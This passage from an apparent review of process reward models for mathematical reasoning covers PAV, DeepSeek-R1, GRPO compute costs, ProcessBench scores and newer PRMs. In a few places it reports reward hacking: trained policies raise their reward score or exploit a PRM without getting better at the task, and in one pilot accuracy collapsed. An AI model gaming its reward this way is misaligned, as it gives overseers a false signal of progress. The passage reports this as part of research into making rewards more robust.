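For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues used only the 2B and 9B models. Training with the effective reward was 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient as training with an ORM and gave higher accuracy, by over 6% according to the paper's abstract or over 7% according to its body. The 2B model was the better prover for both policies, even though each policy overtook its prover within a few updates and the team never updated the PAV.

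"Rewarding Progress" attributes the gains to exploration. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution equally, while a PAV still encourages the steps that made progress. The PAV-trained policies also produced more varied solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the ORM-trained 2B policy was less likely to find a right answer than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The PAV-trained policy did not show this drop, and with beam search it solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts.

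DeepSeek reached a different conclusion a few months later, listing PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model R1. It gave three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automated labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at the task, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but found their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures, so the weight of each reason is unclear.

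### Counting the cost of step rewards

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured that computation. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1, samples several solutions to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. Every token in a solution gets the same credit unless a dense reward varies it.

Their main dense reward was a Monte Carlo estimate. They cut each solution into six segments, sampled four rollouts from each of the five cuts, and credited each segment with the change in success rate. This reward estimates the policy's own advantages, so it should add little if Setlur and colleagues' argument is right.

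On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, training with the Monte Carlo reward scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only training after the same number of updates. But rollouts from the cuts made up 91% of the tokens generated in the Monte Carlo training. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only training could make 584 updates, compared with 50 for the Monte Carlo version. The table gives each reward's accuracy relative to outcome-only training, in percentage points. The learned critic is a simple model that predicts success from the policy's internal activations and needs no rollouts.

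| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 4 rollouts per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 rollouts per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 rollout per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for changes in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, prediction subtracted from final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The gap is smaller when measured by training time, because the extra rollouts only have to be generated, while outcome-only training spends most of its time on updates. Part of the 14.3-point gap comes from a tight length limit. At first, 73% of the model's solutions ran past 380 tokens, so the model had to learn in every run to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

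Singh and colleagues also gave four rollout-based versions as much training time as outcome-only training needed to use up its token budget. All four scored lower on average than outcome-only training, by 1.1 to 5.2 points, although one of the two 1.1-point deficits was not statistically significant. One version borrowed from VinePPO, a published method that also estimates the policy's own advantages from rollouts. VinePPO had reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster, but with a different training recipe. Singh and colleagues describe their version as an adaptation, not a reproduction.

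In a three-run pilot, they also tried step scores from a ready-made Qwen PRM as the reward. The policy stopped marking its final answers in the required format, and its accuracy fell to about 4%, compared with about 41% for outcome-only training. Adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. This is consistent with DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking.

The study did not include a trained process advantage verifier (PAV) among its dense rewards. The nearest test followed Setlur and colleagues in using a separate prover, a frozen mathematics model that supplied the rollouts. After equal numbers of updates, the average gain was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 5.2), so the result is inconclusive. A PAV would avoid most of the compute in the table because it scores steps without new rollouts during training, though producing its training labels still requires rollouts.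 The PAV paper's sixfold gain is based on a comparison of training iterations, which can be misleading, as the Monte Carlo reward's early lead shows. The matched-compute tests used only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Step rewards may be more useful on problems the policy cannot yet solve. If every sampled solution is wrong, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only in that case and relies on final answers otherwise. Before training, its 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems. The paper reports that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

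Singh and colleagues saw no such benefit from a Monte Carlo reward on a set of very hard problems, where training with it scored 4.3 points lower than outcome-only training over three runs. The two results are compatible because, when a policy almost never reaches the right answer, its rollouts rarely succeed from any step and so can't show which steps are better. A PRM trained on other problems can still give those steps different scores.

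## Can the models find the errors? ProcessBench and its follow-up

Most of the results so far concern final answers. A PRM can do well on such tests without recognising bad steps, because it gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. *ProcessBench*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024), is a more direct test. It asks models to find the first wrong step in a solution and compares their responses with human experts' judgements.

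### Naming the first wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, 400 of them to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets include olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen family and Meta's Llama family wrote the solutions. Some models split their work into many fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so the team used a language model to re-divide the solutions into steps of similar size.

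A model taking the test must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Later steps do not count, because it is debatable whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong one is itself wrong. One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The solution ends up with cos 28° instead of cos 152°, so the model should name the third step.

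The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. The team therefore gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its labellers. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if needed to get three to agree. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that it kept, the first three annotators were unanimous on only 47.8%.

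The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In an extreme case from the Qwen team's follow-up paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was right about 4.0% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 95.0% of the sound ones. Its F1 score is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / (4.0 + 95.0) = 7.7, whereas a plain average would be 49.5 even though the model approved almost everything.

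### Errors behind right answers

Half of the ProcessBench solutions have the right final answer, but many of these contain an error. The share with an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. It was higher on harder problems for all the models that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others.

These are not natural error rates, because the team fixed the numbers of right and wrong answers in advance, balanced its selection between weaker and stronger models, and dropped solutions the annotators disagreed on. But Zhang and colleagues also checked a random sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions with right answers, and again found more hidden errors on harder problems.

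This undermines Monte Carlo labels, because many successful rollouts on olympiad problems may rely on faulty reasoning, either in the step being tested or in the rollout itself. Sampling more rollouts does not help, because the extra ones can have the same flaw. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, since it would also reward these solutions.

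### The first scores

The team tested PRMs alongside critic models, which are general language models prompted to check a solution step by step and name the first error. The table gives F1 scores as of December 2024. Skywork-PRM-7B, from the Chinese company Skywork, was the best PRM released by other groups.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
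| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The team did not test OmegaPRM or a process advantage verifier.

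Skywork's PRM scored slightly higher than the PRM800K model on GSM8K but less than half as high on the two hardest sets. PRM800K's human labels generalized better to olympiad problems, although they cover only MATH. Most of the PRM800K model's ability to find errors comes from these labels, since its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored only 19.9 as a critic without them. The same Qwen model averaged 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data, so Math-Shepherd's older base model does not explain its low score.

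Critic models can reason at length before giving a verdict. On the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, tried the suspect rule on an angle of 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs and correctly identified the step with the error. Reasoning like this takes more computation than scoring with a PRM, and the open critics in the table also benefited from a majority vote over eight attempts. Small critics did badly. Llama 3.1 averaged 5.1 with 8 billion parameters and 52.7 with 70 billion.

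### Three kinds of label, two rankings

The PRMs tested in ProcessBench differ in more than their labels. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a more controlled comparison in which every PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to judge each step. For human labels, they used 264,000 samples from PRM800K.

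They then tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. For best-of-8, they scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and they averaged accuracy over seven sets of problems.

| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

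The three PRMs ranked in opposite order on the two tests. In best-of-8, all three scored below the 66.2% reached by a majority vote among the same solutions.

The reversal is small. The best-of-8 results differ by at most one point, compared with 16 points on ProcessBench. About two-thirds of the best-of-8 gap between Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one problem set, Minerva Math, and human labels were slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes between PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

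The detailed ProcessBench results fit the known faults of Monte Carlo labels. On GSM8K, where solutions with right answers rarely contain errors, the Monte Carlo model did best of the three, scoring 74.0. On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54.4% of the error-free solutions, compared with 95.4% for the model trained on judge labels. One would expect this if rollouts often failed on hard problems, giving correct steps bad labels.

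### Why answer selection can favour the worse judge

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a policy's only two solutions to the pen problem are "3 × 12 + 8 = 44; 44 ÷ 4 = 11" and "12 − 8 = 4; 4 + 3 = 7". A PRM that assesses the reasoning may well give a higher score to the first solution, which follows a sensible plan with one slip, and best-of-N counts that choice as a failure. A PRM whose scores merely track the final answer gives a higher score to the second, and best-of-N counts that choice as a success because 7 is correct.

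Many PRMs missed such errors. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in an average of 3.8%, and the model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Some PRMs also behaved much like ORMs. For four of them, including the released Math-Shepherd model, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence when step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum.

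The rule for combining step scores also affects the results. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts success from the current point onwards, so its score for the last step covers the whole solution. For such PRMs, using that score alone worked better than taking the product or the minimum, but the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The comparison in the table used products, which put the Monte Carlo model at a disadvantage, so the combining rule cannot explain its lead.

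### Keeping the labels that agree

The team then combined its two automatic methods, keeping only solutions for which the judge and Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

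The filter also affected whether hard or soft labels worked better. With 3 million samples, the two did about equally well. After the team filtered the data down to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. The MiPS and OmegaPRM teams had found soft labels better, but they didn't use a judge to check the labels. The results probably differ because the judge removes many of the wrong steps that earned a good hard label through one lucky rollout, while soft labels still mark down many correct steps.

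Zhang and colleagues used filtered hard labels to train two PRMs for release. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. The smaller model outscored the judge that had helped label its training data, which scores 61.2 as a critic. It also beat majority vote in best-of-8 by 1.4 points. Both PRMs may have benefited from familiarity, since Qwen models wrote the solutions they were trained on and many of those in ProcessBench.

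A model's skill at selecting answers is a poor guide to its skill at finding errors. In best-of-8, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9%, close to the larger PRM's 69.3%. On ProcessBench, where the team had the ORM score each partial solution, it reached only 38.9.

### Does a useful reward have to find errors?

Three months before the "Lessons" paper, Setlur and colleagues argued that a useful reward measures progress and need not measure correctness. If they are right, a low ProcessBench score is not a defect in a PRM meant for search or training.

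Some later evidence supports part of this. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without step labels or known answers. They took the probabilities a general language model gave for steps being correct or incorrect, computed over many solutions at once, and trained the PRM to place the first error where those probabilities made it most plausible. Their model, uPRM, averages about 48 on ProcessBench, far below Qwen's filtered 7B model. However, in best-of-8 selection using the score of the last step, uPRM reached 60.1% on three problem sets, compared with 60.6% for Qwen's model and 60.4% for Math-Shepherd.

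uPRM also held up better as a training reward. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM built the same way but on human labels, the policy learned to exploit the reward within 50 iterations. Training the same policy with uPRM ran to the end without such a collapse. But uPRM is still an attempt to measure correctness, only a less accurate one. Its success shows that ProcessBench scores predict usefulness poorly. It does not show that progress is the better thing to measure.

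Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got mixed results in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, where they trained a PRM on both human step labels and final-answer labels. The model estimates the chance that each step breaks sound reasoning or repairs an earlier error. The table compares it with versions trained on only one kind of label.

| Training labels | Best-of-N (%) | Beam search (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
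|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and answers | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 |

Removing the step labels made almost no difference to best-of-N but hurt search, training and error finding. This suggests that being able to find errors is of some use beyond ProcessBench. However, the version trained only on steps was slightly better at finding errors than the one trained only on answers, but almost ten points worse in beam search.

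The argument for rewarding progress also concerns only accuracy, not OpenAI's safety case for step scores. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench with the supervision of highly capable AI systems in mind. A PRM that misses wrong steps fails at that task, no matter how many correct answers it selects.

### Newer methods and scores

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a PRM reason before it scores, which is the main advantage of a critic. For each step, the model writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step. It then uses the program's output to answer yes or no, and the probability of "yes" becomes the score. The training set has only 23,000 examples, all from MATH. The initial labels come from rollouts, and a step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A judge then checks these labels, and the team discards any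 solution on which the judge and the rollouts disagree.

The 7B version of GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a PRM trained on the same data without written reasoning. Averaging eight attempts raised the score to 80.5, and a 32B version reached 82.6 with the same averaging. The new labels helped much less than the reasoning, since ordinary hard labels still gave 73.2. QwQ-32B, the critic that wrote the reasoning in GenPRM's training data, scores 83.7, so the main benefit of GenPRM is that a smaller model can come close to that score.

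Other researchers have tried to repair Monte Carlo labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a judge to check whether each successful rollout reached the answer by correcting the step under test. If it did, the rollout no longer counts as evidence that the step was correct. This raised a 7B model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. The team then retrained the PRM several times, replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differed strongly, and the score rose to 57.4. This roughly matches the score of the model trained on PRM800K, though the new method used no human step labels.

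Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid rollouts altogether. Their PRM, LCA, learns only from whether each final answer is right, on the assumption that a solution fails exactly when at least one step is wrong. If p_t is the predicted chance that the solution contains an error by step t, the prediction for the whole solution is

Σ w_t p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α)

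The weights w_t favour the most suspect points, and α controls how strongly. With α = 1 and error chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Training adjusts the step predictions until these weighted averages match the known outcomes. LCA scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while PRMs the team trained from the same base model with Math-Shepherd's and OmegaPRM's methods scored 27.8 and 30.8. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that solutions with right answers but hidden errors violate the assumption. LCA also still scores well below PRMs trained on human labels.

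Progress among PRMs has since slowed. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a 14B model that assesses each step with the rest of the solution and its own earlier verdicts as input. It scored 75.8, about the same as a single attempt by the 7B GenPRM. The highest score in the paper's comparison is still o1-mini's 87.9, from 2024. The comparison includes no general language model released since then, so it does not show how well the best current models perform.

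Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the same task in *LSR-Ben*, using 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Both PRMs and general language models did markedly worse than in mathematics. PRMs tended to overlook errors, while the general models more often reported errors that were not there.
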